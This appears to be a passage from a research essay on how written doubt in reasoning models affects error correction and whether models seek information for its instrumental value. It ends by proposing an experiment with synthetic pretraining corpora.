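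They tested this on failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models. They cut each solution off partway through, added a short expression of doubt that did not say what was wrong, and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the correct answer. Restarting from the same point without the doubt also corrected some attempts, but far fewer when the cut came late. When 90% of the solution was already written, this corrected almost none, while adding the doubt still helped.

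So written doubt can change what a model does next. However, the researchers added it only to attempts they knew had failed. A model working alone has to determine when to produce expressions of doubt, and the same words might turn some correct solutions into wrong ones.

Models are not obviously good at this timing. Across four reasoning-trained models, 24.4% of the corrections that began with unprompted doubt were in solutions that had gone wrong. This figure doesn't show whether the timing was good unless we also know how often the solutions were wrong. If 24% of them were, the models could have done as well by doubting at random.

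Kou and colleagues ran a test that avoids this problem. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences:

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Both versions of the model say "wait" more often when there is an error than when there isn't. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to say it when there is an error, but also slightly more likely to say it when there isn't. If one in ten partial solutions contained an error, the trained model's "wait" would be justified about 24% of the time. So "wait" can be a useful signal of error even with a figure as low as Kim and colleagues'.

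Models tend to perform worse when they are kept from expressing doubt. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", the scores of two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes found other ways to express uncertainty. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 800 of their own correct solutions written without any doubt. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, then solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, down from 24. Fine-tuning itself could have caused some of that drop, because the researchers compared the model with the original and not with one fine-tuned on 800 ordinary solutions.

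Kim and colleagues also prove that a model that occasionally expresses doubt will eventually eliminate its uncertainty about the answer. The proof assumes that, whenever much uncertainty remains, each expression of doubt reduces it by at least a fixed amount. This assumption covers most of what a sceptic would dispute, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

In all these cases, doubt leads a model to re-examine the information it already has. For the model to seek new information, doubt must also lead it to ask, search or test. Kim and colleagues expect written doubt to matter less when a model can get outside observations, because a surprising search result can expose an error by itself.

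To check whether a model responds to what it finds, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose in their survey, *From Search to Decision*, changing only the latest search result and keeping the task, the earlier steps and the remaining budget the same. A model that is really inquiring should search again after an unhelpful result and stop after a decisive one. A similar experiment could insert "I'm not sure" before a choice and measure whether the model buys a useful test more often or only writes more.

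### Would a model pay for information it cannot use?

Information-seeking is instrumental when the player wants information to improve a later decision, and intrinsic when the player wants it even if no decision depends on it. Reinforcement learning on task success rewards only the instrumental kind. CoBRA, one of the methods Huang and colleagues survey, makes this explicit by comparing how a model does with and without a tool and using the difference to teach the model when the tool is worth using.

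The instrumental value of a piece of information is

value = (expected reward if the player sees it before choosing) − (expected reward if the player chooses without it)

assuming the player makes the best choice in each case. Suppose 100 points are in one of two boxes and the player picks a box. Before picking, the player can buy a hint that is right 90% of the time. Without the hint, the player expects 50 points, and with it 90, so the hint is worth up to 40 points.

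If a computer picked the box first and its pick were final, the hint would be just as informative about where the points are, but it could no longer change the reward, so its instrumental value would be zero. The player would find out the result at the end anyway. A purely instrumental player would give up as many as 40 points for the hint in the original game and none in this one. Varying the number of points required for the hint would show how much a model is willing to give up in each game.

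A model might buy the useless hint for reasons other than curiosity. It might not have understood that the pick was final, so the experimenter should ask it whether the hint could change its reward. It might also treat any tool in the prompt as something it is supposed to use. To test for this, a third version of the experiment could offer a blank message at the same price. If the model buys blank messages as readily as hints, it is buying out of habit rather than seeking information.

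Reasoning training could well produce such a habit. In most training tasks with a search tool, searching has little penalty and often helps, so a model has little chance to learn when searching is pointless. A model trained with a novelty bonus, like the one Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2, might look curious in the box game only because of that bonus.

No published study seems to have run this test on a language model. The one-choice games in the horizon task are a weak version of it, but choosing a machine there also brings a reward, so they don't separate information-seeking from reward-seeking.

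*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) comes closer in another respect. To isolate models' preferences about which information to pursue, it simulates interviews without the conversation. However, preferring one topic to another is different from giving something up for an answer that changes nothing.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would teach information-seeking to a model whose pretraining data is known. Existing studies have each done only part of this. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew their pretraining data but did not study information-seeking. ORBIT taught Qwen3 to gather information in games, but only Qwen's developers know exactly what text it had been trained on.

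The experiment would begin with an artificial corpus describing a small world of levers, boxes and rewards. The text would cover all the skills that exploration requires, such as pulling levers, recording the rewards, comparing averages and counting the rounds left. A program would generate the text, so the experimenters could guarantee that no character ever gives up a reward to learn something. A second corpus would be the same except for a small, known number of passages in which a character does give up a reward to learn something.

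The experimenters would pretrain a base model on each corpus, then train several versions of it with the same tasks and the same amount of training. One version would learn by imitating its own successful games. Another would learn by reinforcement learning that credits each choice with later rewards, and a third by reinforcement learning that credits only the reward from the same round. The third version would get the same practice but have no incentive to explore, as with the safe and unknown arms described earlier. The experimenters should test all versions at the same temperature and with the same thinking setting.

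The next step is to search the base models thoroughly for the behaviour. A single choice of the unknown arm would not demonstrate information-seeking, because a random player makes it half the time. A better test is a session of 20 games, ten with one round and ten with many. An information-seeker should try the unknown arm first in every long game and take the safe arm in every one-round game. A random player would match this pattern in about one session in a million. Ten million sessions should therefore contain about ten matches by chance, and only a clearly higher rate would show that the base model already had the behaviour. The experimenters should repeat the search with many prompts, including some that hint at exploring.

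If reinforcement learning produced the behaviour only with the second corpus, it would be amplifying what the text had shown. If it also produced the behaviour with the first corpus, and only when later rewards counted, that would be strong evidence that it had recombined separate parts of the behaviour. This would also support a limited version of the absence claim, since the first corpus contained those parts but no example of the whole behaviour.

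The trained models would then need to transfer the skill to an unfamiliar kind of task. A model that has only learned to try whatever is new would do well on another set of slot machines, but it would do badly in Guiomar and colleagues' four-button game, where the most informative button is usually the one that already looks most likely to be right. It would also do badly in the box game, which offers a new hint that is not worth its price. A model that presses the likeliest button in the first game and refuses the useless hint in the second, without training on either, would have learned something about the value of information.
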